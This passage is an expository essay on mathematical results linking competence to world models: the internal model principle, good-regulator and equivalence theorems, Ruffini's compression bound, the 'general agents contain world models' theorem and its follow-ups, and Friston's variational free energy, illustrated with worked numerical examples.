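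The linear theorem therefore gives "model" a fairly substantial meaning, but the model can be very small. An integrator embodies the assumption that the draught is constant and stores the amount of heat needed to offset it. It has no information about the weather or the broken window, and an equally large leak elsewhere would affect it in the same way.

### The assumptions behind the general version

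Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, restated the principle for plain sets and functions so that it would not depend on linear equations. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine what this more abstract line of work assumes. They divide the world into an environment that generates disturbances, a plant, and a controller that observes the plant and has to regulate it. Neither the plant nor the controller affects the environment.

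They then assume that regulation succeeds, meaning that from any starting point the whole system eventually enters a set of target states and stays there. They also assume that once the system is in those states, the controller runs autonomously, so its next state depends only on its current one. Finally, they assume that in the long run each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

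In their definition for autonomous systems, system A is a model of system B if a mapping sends B's states onto A's and respects how both change over time. For example, if the wind on the dial cycles through 0, 1, 2 and 3, a switch that alternates between "even" and "odd" is a coarse-grained model of it. Advancing the wind by one step and then checking whether it is even gives the same answer as checking first and then flipping the switch.

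Without the last assumption, Baltieri and colleagues can show that the controller is a model of the whole system, including the plant and the controller itself. The proof is short. It maps each state of the whole system to the controller's part of that state, and the autonomy assumption ensures that the controller's state determines its next one. Adding the last assumption makes the controller a model of the environment alone, since each environment state then fixes the state of everything else. Baltieri and colleagues find this assumption hard to motivate. It fails if, in the same weather, a room may settle at either 19°C or 20°C depending on its initial temperature.

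These proofs come close to assuming what they conclude. A reader made this complaint about Harwood's separate explainer, *The internal model principle*, and Harwood replied, "That sounds about right". He added that the interesting part is the claim that the assumptions naturally hold when a controller is doing its job.

That claim is doubtful for autonomy. Baltieri and colleagues point out that a controller working with noise has to keep reacting to stay within its margin of error, so it is never autonomous. *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* considers treating small errors as zero, but warns that in some systems the errors might grow until they matter. Requiring autonomy would also exclude any system that keeps updating its internal state from observations, which includes most things we would call intelligent.

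Thobani argues that even a system that meets all the assumptions may not have a real model. He criticises Wonham's version, which also assumes that the controller's history reveals the environment's starting state. This rules out a controller that never changes while its environment does. Thobani's counterexample is a bicycle's suspension spring on bumpy ground that gradually levels out. The spring's length corresponds one-to-one with the height of the ground, so it changes as the ground does, and Thobani shows that this system satisfies Wonham's assumptions. Yet the spring has information about the ground only while the ground is pressing on it, and nobody could use it to predict the next bump.

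One could reply by requiring that the environment no longer affects the controller once regulation is perfect. Thobani's second example is designed to meet this requirement. Waves on a beach alternate between high and low. If the first wave is high, it throws a rock up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. The rock then stays there, and its radioactive emissions act as a clock. Its position and clock together determine the height of every later wave, so one can group the rock's states to match the waves, even though the match serves no function for the rock.

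The example is less decisive if the clock counts waves, because then "on the beach at an even count" identifies a high wave and a person could use the rock to predict the sea. It works better if the clock's states follow no simple pattern, so that a person would already have to know the waves to group the states. Neither the spring nor the rock produces the usable predictions that Thobani requires of a genuine model.

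### Being a model and having a model

A switch that alternates with the wind behaves like the wind, but we might want a model to be more like a belief about the wind. Virgo and colleagues describe this as the difference between being a model and having one, using terms from the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Manos Tsakiris. A system is a model of something if it behaves like a simplified copy of that thing, and it has a model if its internal states encode beliefs about that thing.

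Baltieri and colleagues show that, in the setting of the internal model principle, the first implies the second. They reverse the mapping from the world to the controller, so that each controller state corresponds to the set of world states that lead to it. One can read this set as a belief about which world states are possible, with no probabilities attached. When the switch is at "even", the belief is that the wind is 0 or 2, and one step later it is that the wind is 1 or 3. These beliefs change consistently, as they would under a version of Bayes' rule that only tracks whether each state is possible.

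This is a very limited kind of Bayesian reasoning, because the observations never make a difference. The beliefs attributed to the switch also include a cruder model of the wind than the true one. In reality 0 is always followed by 1, but in this model it could be followed by 1 or 3.

Virgo and colleagues then start from the idea of an agent having a model and prove a more general theorem. In their setup, each of the agent's internal states determines an action, and its next state depends on its current state and what it senses. The environment responds to each action by changing state and producing the next sensation. Time moves in steps and nothing is random.

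An observer chooses which combinations of agent state and environment state count as success, and these form the good set. This lets the theorem cover both a thermostat that regulates a room and an animal that regulates its own temperature. A regulating set is a non-empty part of the good set that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists.

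For example, a thermostat might have two states, "on" and "off". The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. After each step, the thermostat switches on if the room is at 19°C or below, switches off if it is at 21°C or above, and otherwise stays the same. If success means staying between 19°C and 21°C, the regulating set contains "on" with 19°C or 20°C and "off" with 20°C or 21°C. Each of these four combinations leads to another of the four at the next step.

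For each agent state, the belief map gives the set of environment states that occur with it in the regulating set. An observer can therefore interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at 19°C or 20°C when it is on, and at 20°C or 21°C when it is off. Suppose it is on and, after the next step, detects neither threshold. Someone reasoning perfectly would conclude that the room is at exactly 20°C, but the belief attributed to the thermostat is still 19°C or 20°C. Virgo and colleagues allow this because they let an agent forget information as long as it never rules out a state that is still possible.

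The equivalence theorem states that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it in this way, with beliefs that update consistently and imply that its goal is being met. The proof matches each part of one definition to a part of the other. The regulating set is non-empty exactly when the agent has a consistent belief in at least one state. It lies inside the good set exactly when every belief implies that the goal is being met. The agent and environment can't leave the set exactly when the beliefs update consistently, because both conditions require every combination the beliefs allow to be followed by another they allow.

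This theorem covers every good regulator in its setup, and it doesn't require the agent to observe its whole environment. But this generality means that some of the models are trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has a single state and does nothing. If a door stays open with the doorstop in place, the theorem lets us interpret the doorstop as believing that the door is in one of the acceptable states. That belief never changes, because the doorstop never changes. The model of the door could be very detailed, but none of the detail would depend on the doorstop.

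Their example at the other extreme is a detective who looks for clues and interviews witnesses until only one suspect remains. The theorem attributes beliefs to the detective too, but these change with what she finds out, and her success depends on the changes. The thermostat is somewhere in between. Because of cases like the doorstop, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice to begin designing a regulator by building a model.

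The attributed model depends partly on the observer, who decides where the agent ends, what its goal is, and which regulating set to use. Suppose a more tolerant observer counts anything from 18°C to 22°C as success and uses the largest regulating set. This observer attributes vaguer beliefs to the same thermostat, namely that the room is between 18°C and 21°C when the thermostat is on, and between 19°C and 22°C when it is off. The choice is not arbitrary, because the thermostat's behaviour has to be consistent with the beliefs the observer attributes to it. Virgo and colleagues suggest that one might reduce the observer's role by comparing every possible interpretation or by finding biological reasons to prefer some of them.

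The theorem poses a problem for the proposed definition because it always allows a model identical to the environment. The doorstop's model and the detective's can therefore both match the environment perfectly, and as long as each starts inside its regulating set, neither ever holds a false belief. They differ in how much their beliefs depend on their own states and in how specific those beliefs become, but a divergence between model and environment measures neither. The theorem also applies only to systems without randomness, and Virgo and colleagues say that extending it to random ones is not straightforward. They see a resemblance to the synchronisation map in Friston's work, discussed below, but don't know whether the two are precisely related.

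### Regulation as compression

Ruffini treats both the world and the regulator as computer programs, and measures the information in a piece of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it, called the data's Kolmogorov complexity, K. A record of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the record itself.

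The two programs interact for a fixed number of steps and leave a record of the regulated quantity. Ruffini compares this with the record when the regulator is switched off:

Δ = K(record with regulator off) − K(record with regulator on)

A regulator is good if this gap is positive. M is the model content defined earlier, the number of bits that the world and the regulator share. In this theory, even the on/off thermostat has a model, because its rule reflects, for example, the fact that heating raises the temperature.

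His main theorem is probabilistic, but the probabilities are those of an observer who has seen the record and wonders which two programs produced it. Before seeing it, the observer gives each program a probability that halves with every extra bit of length. Afterwards, for some constant C, the probability of any particular world W and regulator R satisfies

P(W, R | record) ≤ C · 2^(M − Δ)

The proof relies on the world's program being able to produce the off record by itself, so the world must be at least about as complex as that record. If the gap is 100 bits and a particular world and regulator share only 20 bits, the probability of that pair is at most C · 2^(−80). Ruffini concludes that a large gap makes it exponentially unlikely that the world and regulator share little information.

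This conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem limits each pair separately and there may be a huge number of them. For example, suppose a machine prints 1,000 random-looking bits unless it receives a stop signal, in which case it prints zeros. A regulator that only sends the signal creates a gap of nearly 1,000 bits but shares almost no information with the machine. Any one such machine is extremely improbable, but there are about 2^1000 of them, one for each string it could print, and their combined probability need not be small. Ruffini states the bound for all pairs that share little information, without adding up their probabilities.

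His paper also gives a sharper bound, with an extra factor of 2^(−K(R)). A regulator can't share more bits than it contains, apart from a small constant, so this factor cancels any advantage from sharing. The bound for a regulator with a rich model is then no higher than C · 2^(−Δ), the same as for one that shares nothing. But among pairs with equally complex worlds and equally complex regulators, each extra shared bit roughly doubles the odds of a pair.

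Ruffini's approach has some advantages for a definition of intelligence. It makes model content a matter of degree, applies to a single run, and doesn't need the assumptions of the internal model principle. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed in general, but he suggests estimating the gap with ordinary compression software. However, a regulator can share a lot of information with the world and still have a large model error. A regulator that contained the world's record with every 0 and 1 swapped would share as many bits with the world as one that contained an exact copy. If it used the swapped record as its forecast, it would be wrong every time.

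### The theorems compared

| Theorem | Main assumptions | Sense of "model" | Is a trivial model allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth, one round | Highest expected utility, no needless variation | Actions depend only on the posterior | Yes, if one action is always best |
| Wentworth, two rounds | Optimal play, costly memory, sufficiently varied later tasks | The stored summary is equivalent to the posterior | Only if the observation carries no information about the system |
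| Harwood | Lowest entropy, no needless randomness or variation | Actions depend only on the posterior | Yes |
| Internal model principle, linear version | Exact regulation that survives small changes | A copy of the disturbance's dynamics inside the feedback loop | No, but an integrator is enough for a constant disturbance |
| Internal model principle, as Baltieri and colleagues state it | Guaranteed success, then a controller that runs autonomously; a further assumption for a model of the environment alone | A coarse-grained copy | Yes, such as a controller with one state |
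| Virgo and colleagues | No randomness, and a regulating set exists | Beliefs that an observer can consistently attribute | Yes, such as the doorstop |
| Ruffini | No randomness, and a simpler record with the regulator on | Bits shared by world and regulator | Not by definition, but a stop signal can create a large gap with almost no shared bits |

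## Recovering a model of the environment from an agent's choices

A doorstop counts as a good regulator because it has only one job. An agent that has to achieve many different goals in the same environment is much less able to succeed without knowing how the environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this idea precise in *General agents contain world models* by proving that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals, someone who sees only its choices can work out approximately how its environment behaves.

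Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind were responding to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without any explicit representation of it. Many recent AI systems seem to support Brooks, since they handle a wide range of tasks without having a model built into them. The theorem implies that such systems must still learn a model, at least in the theorem's sense of the word, if they are general enough.

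### Environments, goals and competence

The environment in the theorem is a controlled Markov process with a finite number of states, in which the agent has a finite number of actions (at least two). The probability P of moving to a next state s′ depends only on the current state s and the action a. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the environment is fully observed, so the agent always knows which state it is in.

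The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. These can be combined into a sequence, and a goal can also allow a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have the goal of either repairing a machine, which takes a fixed series of steps, or finding an engineer and raising the alarm. Which one it should attempt depends on how likely each is to work. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

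A goal-conditioned policy is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and gives the agent's next action. Richens and colleagues assume that this rule is deterministic, but not that it is optimal. Their regret bound requires the agent's chance of success, for every goal up to depth n, to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If the best possible agent would achieve some goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

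A model, in this theorem, is an estimate of every transition probability in the environment, with a limit on how wrong each estimate can be. The theorem states that the policy alone determines such an estimate, P̂, and that for any depth n above 1

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The limit shrinks as the agent manages deeper goals or fails less often. For an action that works with probability 0.7, it takes these values:

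| Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

Depth can therefore make up for unreliability. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 201 reveals as much as a perfect agent on goals of depth 21. When the failure rate is small and the depth is large, the error shrinks faster than the table indicates, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

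### How to extract a probability

Suppose an outsider wants to know how often action a works in a particular state, and the true figure is 0.7. The outsider gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can begin by taking action a and then get at most k successes in ten tries, or it can begin with another action b and then get more than k successes. The agent can't control how many tries succeed, so its best option is to choose the likelier alternative, and its first action shows which it chose.

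Between tries, the agent has to return to the original state. It can always do this eventually, and the goal has no deadline, so no other probability in the environment affects the agent's chances of success. A goal with ten tries has depth 21, because each try involves two sub-goals (returning to the state to take the action, and getting the specified result) and the opening action adds one.

The outsider then raises k and watches for the point at which the agent changes its mind:

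| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | A perfect agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than k |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than k |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most k |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most k |

The agent switches at k = 7, so the outsider estimates the probability as 7/10. Richens and colleagues also use a version that subtracts half a success, which gives 0.65. If the agent is perfect, switching at 7 shows only that the probability is between about 0.64 and 0.74. More tries would narrow this range. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, because at k = 6 and k = 7 the worse alternative is still more than half as likely as the better one.

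The outsider can build a complete model of the environment by repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state. The agent never has to carry out the tries, because the outsider needs only its first action. The proof requires the agent to be competent only at the goals the outsider uses, a tiny fraction of all goals of that depth.

### Agents that pursue only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also show that the result fails for agents that care only about the next step. Suppose such an agent chooses between two levers that work 70% and 60% of the time. It only needs to know which lever is better, and would make the same choice if they worked 20% and 10% of the time.

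The proof considers environments in which every action has the same effects. Every choice is optimal in these environments, so even a perfect agent's choices cannot narrow any transition probability down from the full range of 0 to 1.

Longer goals change this by making the agent compare a probability with many different thresholds, much as the varied later tasks do in Wentworth's second theorem. One-step bets like those described earlier would do the same, but goals in this framework are either met or missed and have no stakes.

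### The numerical experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. For instance, if an action works 70% of the time, three successes in a row (0.343) are more likely than one failure (0.3), but four in a row (0.240) are less likely. If the agent chooses correctly in both cases, we can infer that the action's success probability is between 0.68 and 0.72.

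The experimenters used an environment with 20 states, 5 actions and randomly generated transition probabilities, with at most five possible outcomes for each action in each state. They trained the agents on records of random actions that ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. They then extracted a model from each agent's choices and compared it with the true probabilities.

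The average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.171, with 500 steps of training and goals of depth 10, to 0.031, with 10,000 steps and goals of depth 200 or more. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which broke the theorem's main assumption. Their failure rate in the theorem's sense was therefore 1, and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. But the average error still fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth that the agents could handle with an average failure rate of 4%. In this environment at least, the probabilities could be recovered from agents that were competent only on average.

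The experiment is weaker evidence against Brooks than it may seem, because every agent in it had an explicit model. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its training record and planned with those estimates. The extraction procedure had no access to the estimates, so the experiment shows that the procedure can find an existing model, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model ends up with one.

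Deeper goals also helped the least-trained agents very little. Their error fell only from 0.171 at depth 10 to 0.155 at depth 600, probably because the procedure was accurately recovering their mistaken estimates. Richens and colleagues show that the procedure recovers an agent's subjective model if the agent is near-optimal according to that model, even if it is not near-optimal in reality. Only the agent's success shows that the beliefs implied by its choices are close to the truth.

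### Changing the environment instead of the goal

In an earlier theorem, the environment varies and the goal stays fixed. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that has to make good decisions after someone has intervened in its environment. They show that the agent's decisions reveal a causal model, which specifies which variables affect which others and with what probabilities. With a causal model, you can predict what happens if a drug lowers a fever, which you couldn't do just from knowing that fever and infection tend to occur together.

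The proof again relies on finding the point at which a decision changes. In the town where it rains on 80% of days, suppose that carrying an umbrella is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 50%, and that a machine keeps the town dry on a randomly chosen fraction q of days. The chance of rain is then 0.8(1 − q), so a resident who knows q and decides perfectly will stop carrying the umbrella when q passes 0.375. An observer who sees this and knows the 50% threshold can calculate the natural chance of rain as 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8. A newcomer who thinks it naturally rains on half of all days would leave the umbrella at home as soon as the machine was switched on.

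Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of this kind, an observer can recover the full causal model of everything that affects the agent's utility from the agent's optimal decisions under every such intervention. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the observer may miss some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt call the result a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem.

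Their conditions are demanding. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including random mixtures of interventions, and know which one has occurred. Its decision must also have no effect on the parts of the environment that matter to it, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. This restriction excludes most control problems, although Richens and Everitt expect that the proof could work without it.

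The 2025 theorem covers agents that do affect their environment, but the model it recovers contains less information. Transition probabilities are enough to plan for any goal, but they usually don't determine which of two variables affects the other at the same moment. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

### Random choices and hidden states

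The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always knows what state it is in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

If the agent randomises its choices, the outsider looks at which opening action it takes more often. This works only if the failure rate is below 0.5, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, yet the outsider would learn nothing from its choices. The limit on the error is also looser than in the original theorem. For an action that works 70% of the time and a hundred tries, it rises from 0.046 to 0.069 for a perfect agent, and from 0.059 to 0.109 for one with a failure rate of 0.4.

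The same limit holds when the agent can't see its state, even if every state looks identical to it. Since the goals have no deadline, the agent can act at random until it happens to take the right action in the right state. It only has to think about its first move. Cifuentes points out that the agent could achieve such a goal without ever knowing that it had, because the goal refers to states the agent can't see. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looked the same could be optimal without knowing any of the transition probabilities. He adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

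This is a significant gap for the proposed definition, because animals and robots can check their success only through their senses. We don't yet know how much of the environment we could recover from an agent's competence at that kind of goal.

Cifuentes also requires less of a general agent than the original theorem does. Even a simple-sounding goal such as "at most 7 successes in ten tries" is, in the formal framework, a choice between 968 different sequences of successes and failures. He shows that goals with only two alternatives, such as a run of successes or a run of failures, are enough for an agent that doesn't act at random. The error then shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than in the original general bound.

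### Can an imperfect agent be competent at everything?

The main published objection is that no realistic agent meets the theorem's premise for very deep goals. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents whose actions depend only on the goal and the current state. They prove that if such an agent is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, possibly a very deep one, on which it does worse than that rate allows. For example, an agent that achieves 99% of the best possible success rate on one step achieves only 37% of the best possible rate on a goal that requires repeating that step a hundred times.

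This doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, which applies to any fixed depth. But it undermines Richens and colleagues' conclusion that even an agent with a high failure rate must have an arbitrarily accurate model if it can achieve sufficiently deep goals. For a given imperfect agent of this kind, the failure rate eventually reaches any level below 1 as the goals get deeper, so there is a limit to the accuracy the theorem can guarantee.

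Lu and colleagues also argue that a single failure rate for all goals is too crude, because it depends on whatever the agent does worst. Someone using a website may depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in, and never need to know how the rest of the site works. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. If the agent passes, the error in the extracted probability is at most

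1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

where n is the number of tries and δ, which must be below 0.5, applies only to those goals. With ten tries and a perfect agent, the limit is 0.045, compared with 0.145 in the original theorem. For transitions that fail the test, Lu and colleagues show that any model built from the agent's behaviour must differ substantially from the truth.

The test requires the true probability as an input, which limits its practical use. We can use it to confirm that an agent understands something we already understand, but not to decide whether to trust an agent in an environment we don't know.

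Richens and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, since their proof uses only a small set of goals and their experiment included agents that failed completely on some of them. But the objection still matters for the proposed definition, because if competence requires accuracy only about the transitions an agent relies on, a very capable agent may have a very inaccurate model of its environment as a whole.

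### From competence to a definition

The 2025 theorem is the strongest formal link between competence and modelling among the results covered so far. It compares the extracted model with the true environment, and it excludes trivial models, because a system as simple as a doorstop can't achieve a wide range of goals. But the theorem falls short, in several ways, of showing that intelligence is a small divergence between model and environment.

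One gap is that the theorem limits the absolute error in each probability, not the KL divergence. A small absolute error often means a small divergence too. If an action works 70% of the time and the extracted figure is 65%, the divergence is only 0.006 nats. But if an event has a 1% chance and the outsider uses ten tries, a perfect agent prefers "at most 0" straight away, and the estimate is zero. The absolute error is only 0.01, but the KL divergence is infinite. Replacing zero with a small positive number would make the divergence finite, but the theorem would still allow an agent to be very wrong, in relative terms, about rare events, some of which are important.

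The theorem also doesn't rank agents by the accuracy of their models. A more competent agent has a smaller maximum error, but a less competent one may happen to have the more accurate model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could learn a good model and still fail because it plans badly.

One can also recover a model from an agent that doesn't represent one internally. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people use "world model" loosely, and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing one. As with the earlier theorems, the agent could be a look-up table, though this one would contain enough information to reconstruct the environment approximately. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses a model to plan. To find out, we would have to look inside it, as researchers have done with trained networks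 (discussed below).

Finally, the theorem assumes an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals almost as well as possible. Most people would already call such an agent intelligent, so the theorem shows that a certain kind of intelligence requires an accurate model. The proposed definition also needs the converse, that an accurate model makes an agent intelligent. Richens and Everitt come closest to showing this by proving that an approximately correct causal model contains enough information to identify policies with low regret. But the agent still has to work out those policies and follow them, and the accuracy of its model doesn't measure its ability to do either.

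## Variational free energy and what minimising it does

In the theorems above, an agent's success at something implies that it has a model. Friston starts instead with a single quantity, variational free energy, and proposes that perception, learning and action all serve to reduce it. The divergence between an agent's model and its environment is only one component of free energy, and an agent can reduce its free energy while that divergence grows. Friston's principle therefore does not directly support the proposed definition of intelligence.

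### The quantity and two ways to split it

Suppose a gardener looks at her lawn each morning to judge whether it rained overnight. She thinks it rains on 30% of nights, that the lawn is wet on 90% of mornings after rain, and that dew makes it wet on 20% of other mornings. These figures define her generative model m, which assigns a probability to every combination of hidden state and observation. The probability of rain and a wet lawn is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability of no rain and a wet lawn is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so she expects a wet lawn on 41% of mornings.

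She also has a current belief q about whether it rained, which may differ from the belief that Bayes' rule would give. After an observation o, her variational free energy is

F = Σ q(s) ln [ q(s) / m(s, o) ]

where the sum runs over the hidden states s. If she sees a wet lawn and settles on a 50% chance of rain, F is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.27) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.14) = 0.945 nats.

To see what this number measures, we can write m(s, o) as m(s | o) × m(o). The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and m(o) is the same for every s, so

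F = D( q(s) ‖ m(s | o) ) − ln m(o) = inference gap + surprisal

By Bayes' rule, the probability of rain given a wet lawn is 0.27/0.41 = 65.9%, so the gardener's belief of 50% has an inference gap of 0.053 nats. The surprisal of a wet lawn is −ln 0.41 = 0.892 nats. F is the sum of the two, and since the inference gap is never negative, F is never less than the surprisal.

To calculate its surprisal directly, an agent would have to add up the probabilities of every hidden state that could have produced the observation. The gardener has only two to add, but with 30 yes-or-no unknowns there would be over a billion. Minimising free energy replaces this sum with a search for a good q. McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley (2015), in *A Minimal Active Inference Agent*, caution that F also contains a sum over all hidden states, so it is easier to calculate only if the beliefs and the model have a convenient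 form.

We can also split m(s, o) into m(s) × m(o | s), which gives

F = D( q(s) ‖ m(s) ) − Σ q(s) ln m(o | s) = complexity − accuracy

Complexity is how far the belief has moved from what the agent thought before the observation. Accuracy is how well the belief explains the observation. For a wet lawn, the gardener's options include these:

| Belief in rain | Complexity | Minus accuracy | F | Inference gap |
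|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 1.158 | 1.158 | 0.267 |
| 50% | 0.087 | 0.857 | 0.945 | 0.053 |
| 65.9% | 0.273 | 0.619 | 0.892 | 0 |
| 100% | 1.204 | 0.105 | 1.309 | 0.418 |

If she cared only about accuracy, she would become certain that it had rained, since rain explains a wet lawn better than dew does. The complexity term stops her from drawing too strong a conclusion from one observation.

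### Perception, learning and action

Perception lowers F by changing the belief while the observation and the model stay fixed. It can close the inference gap but can't reduce the surprisal, so once the gardener has seen a wet lawn, changing the belief can't bring F below 0.892.

Learning changes the model. If the lawn is wet far more often than she expected, she can raise her estimate of how often it rains or how often dew forms, and wet mornings will surprise her less.

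Action changes what the agent observes. In the complexity-minus-accuracy form, the observation appears only in the accuracy term, so an agent with a fixed belief lowers F by finding observations that fit it. If the gardener is already 65.9% sure of rain, F is 0.892 if she sees wet ground and 1.865 if she sees dry ground, so to minimise F she should look for a wet patch. But if she updates her belief exactly after each observation, F equals the surprisal. Dry ground then has a lower F (0.528) than wet ground, because her model makes it more likely.

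*The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) explains how a brain might do all this. If the brain's beliefs are bell curves, then with some further approximations F becomes a sum of squared prediction errors, each weighted by the signal's estimated reliability. Neurons could gradually reduce this sum by adjusting their activity, the strength of their connections and the signals they send to muscles. This is a hypothesis about brains, separate from the mathematics of F.

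### From Helmholtz to Friston

Helmholtz proposed that perception is unconscious inference, in which the mind works out the likely causes of its sensations. He also introduced free energy in thermodynamics. Variational free energy has a similar mathematical form, but it describes beliefs, and measuring it in a brain requires first interpreting the brain's state as a probability distribution.

Machine learning researchers combined the two ideas in the 1990s. Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues used a function resembling free energy to train neural networks, which they named Helmholtz machines, to infer the hidden causes of their data. Statisticians were developing the same approach under the name variational inference, which replaces the hard calculation in Bayes' rule with the search for a good q described above.

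Friston applied this to living things in a series of papers that began in the mid-2000s, including *A free energy principle for the brain* (2006, with two colleagues) and a 2010 review that presented the principle as a possible unified theory of the brain. Buckley and colleagues reconstruct the central argument as the claim that an organism survives only if it avoids situations that are highly unusual for its kind. A healthy fish, for example, is nearly always in water. The organism can't calculate how unusual its sensations are (their surprisal), but it can reduce F, which is an upper bound on that surprisal. Friston's main addition was that the organism can reduce F by acting as well as by perceiving.

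### Averaging over the real world

So far, F has measured the gardener's state after one observation. To compare it with the proposed definition, we need its average over the observations she actually gets. Average surprisal, as explained earlier, is entropy plus model error, so

average F = average inference gap + model error + entropy of the observations

Suppose the lawn is in fact wet on 80% of mornings. If the gardener reasons exactly from her model, her inference gap is zero, her model error is 0.318 and the entropy is 0.500, for a total of 0.819 nats. The following table compares this with other things she might do (the rows may not add up exactly because of rounding):

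| The gardener's approach | Inference gap | Model error | Entropy | Average F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the lawn but always believes 30% | 0.277 | 0.318 | 0.500 | 1.096 |
| Reasons exactly from her original model | 0 | 0.318 | 0.500 | 0.819 |
| Also learns that the lawn is wet 80% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Keeps her original model but looks only under an awning | 0 | 0.528 | 0 | 0.528 |
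| Learns that the ground under the awning is always dry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows support the proposed definition. If an agent can't affect what it observes and reasons exactly, its average F is its model error plus a constant, so minimising one minimises the other.

The fourth row shows why this fails for agents that act. The ground under the awning never gets wet, but the gardener's model doesn't allow for the awning and still predicts wet ground 41% of the time. By looking under the awning, she reduces her average free energy from 0.819 to 0.528, while her model error rises from 0.318 to 0.528. Every morning she concludes, by faultless reasoning, that there is only a 5% chance it rained. Minimising free energy is therefore not the same as minimising the divergence between model and environment.

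She could do slightly better by staying with the lawn and learning how often it is wet. But she does best by looking at the ground under the awning and modelling it accurately. Her free energy and model error are then both zero, although she can no longer learn anything about the rain from the ground. This is a mild version of the dark-room objection, discussed below.

The proponents' accounts sometimes conflate these quantities. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) says that minimising variational free energy makes an agent's model a good model of its environment. This is true for a spectator who learns, but not for the gardener under the awning. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) splits F into the inference gap and the surprisal, then says that the divergence (the inference gap) is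 zero when the agent's model perfectly matches the environment. But, as noted earlier, the inference gap can be zero even if the model is badly mistaken.

A model with zero error predicts observations correctly but can still be wrong about their causes. The gardener could account for a lawn that is wet 80% of the time by concluding that it rains on 86% of nights. She could also keep her estimate of 30% and conclude that dew wets the lawn on 76% of dry nights. Both models correctly predict how often the lawn is wet, and they have the same average free energy. But after a wet morning, the first gives a 96% chance that it rained and the second gives 34%. She would need other evidence, such as a rain gauge, to tell which is right. Mazzaglia and colleagues accept that an agent's internal states need not match those of its environment, since the purpose of the internal states is to explain what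 the agent senses.

### Free energy for plans

Variational free energy scores a belief about something the agent has already observed. To choose between plans, an agent has to consider observations it hasn't made yet, and active inference scores these with the expected free energy, G. In one standard form,

G(a) = D( m(o | a) ‖ g(o) ) + Σ m(s | a) H[ m(o | s, a) ]

where a is the plan, g(o) is the distribution of outcomes the agent prefers, and H is entropy. The first term is the preference gap, usually called risk in this literature. The second is the expected ambiguity, which is how unpredictable the observations would remain if the agent knew the hidden state.

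Suppose the gardener now knows that the ground under the awning is always dry. She would rather see dry ground than wet, which we can express as a 75% preference for dry. If she plans to look at the lawn, her model predicts wet ground with 41% probability, so the risk is 0.061. The ambiguity is 0.448, because even if she knew whether it had rained, she couldn't be sure whether the lawn would be wet. Under the awning, the risk is 0.288 and the ambiguity is zero. That total is lower than the lawn's 0.509, so she should look under the awning.

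The same quantity can be rearranged into two other terms:

G(a) = expected surprisal under the preferences − expected information gain

The information gain is how far, on average, the observation would shift the agent's belief about the hidden state. For the lawn this is 0.229 nats, and subtracting it from the expected surprisal of 0.738 again gives 0.509. Under the awning there is nothing to learn, so the information gain is zero.

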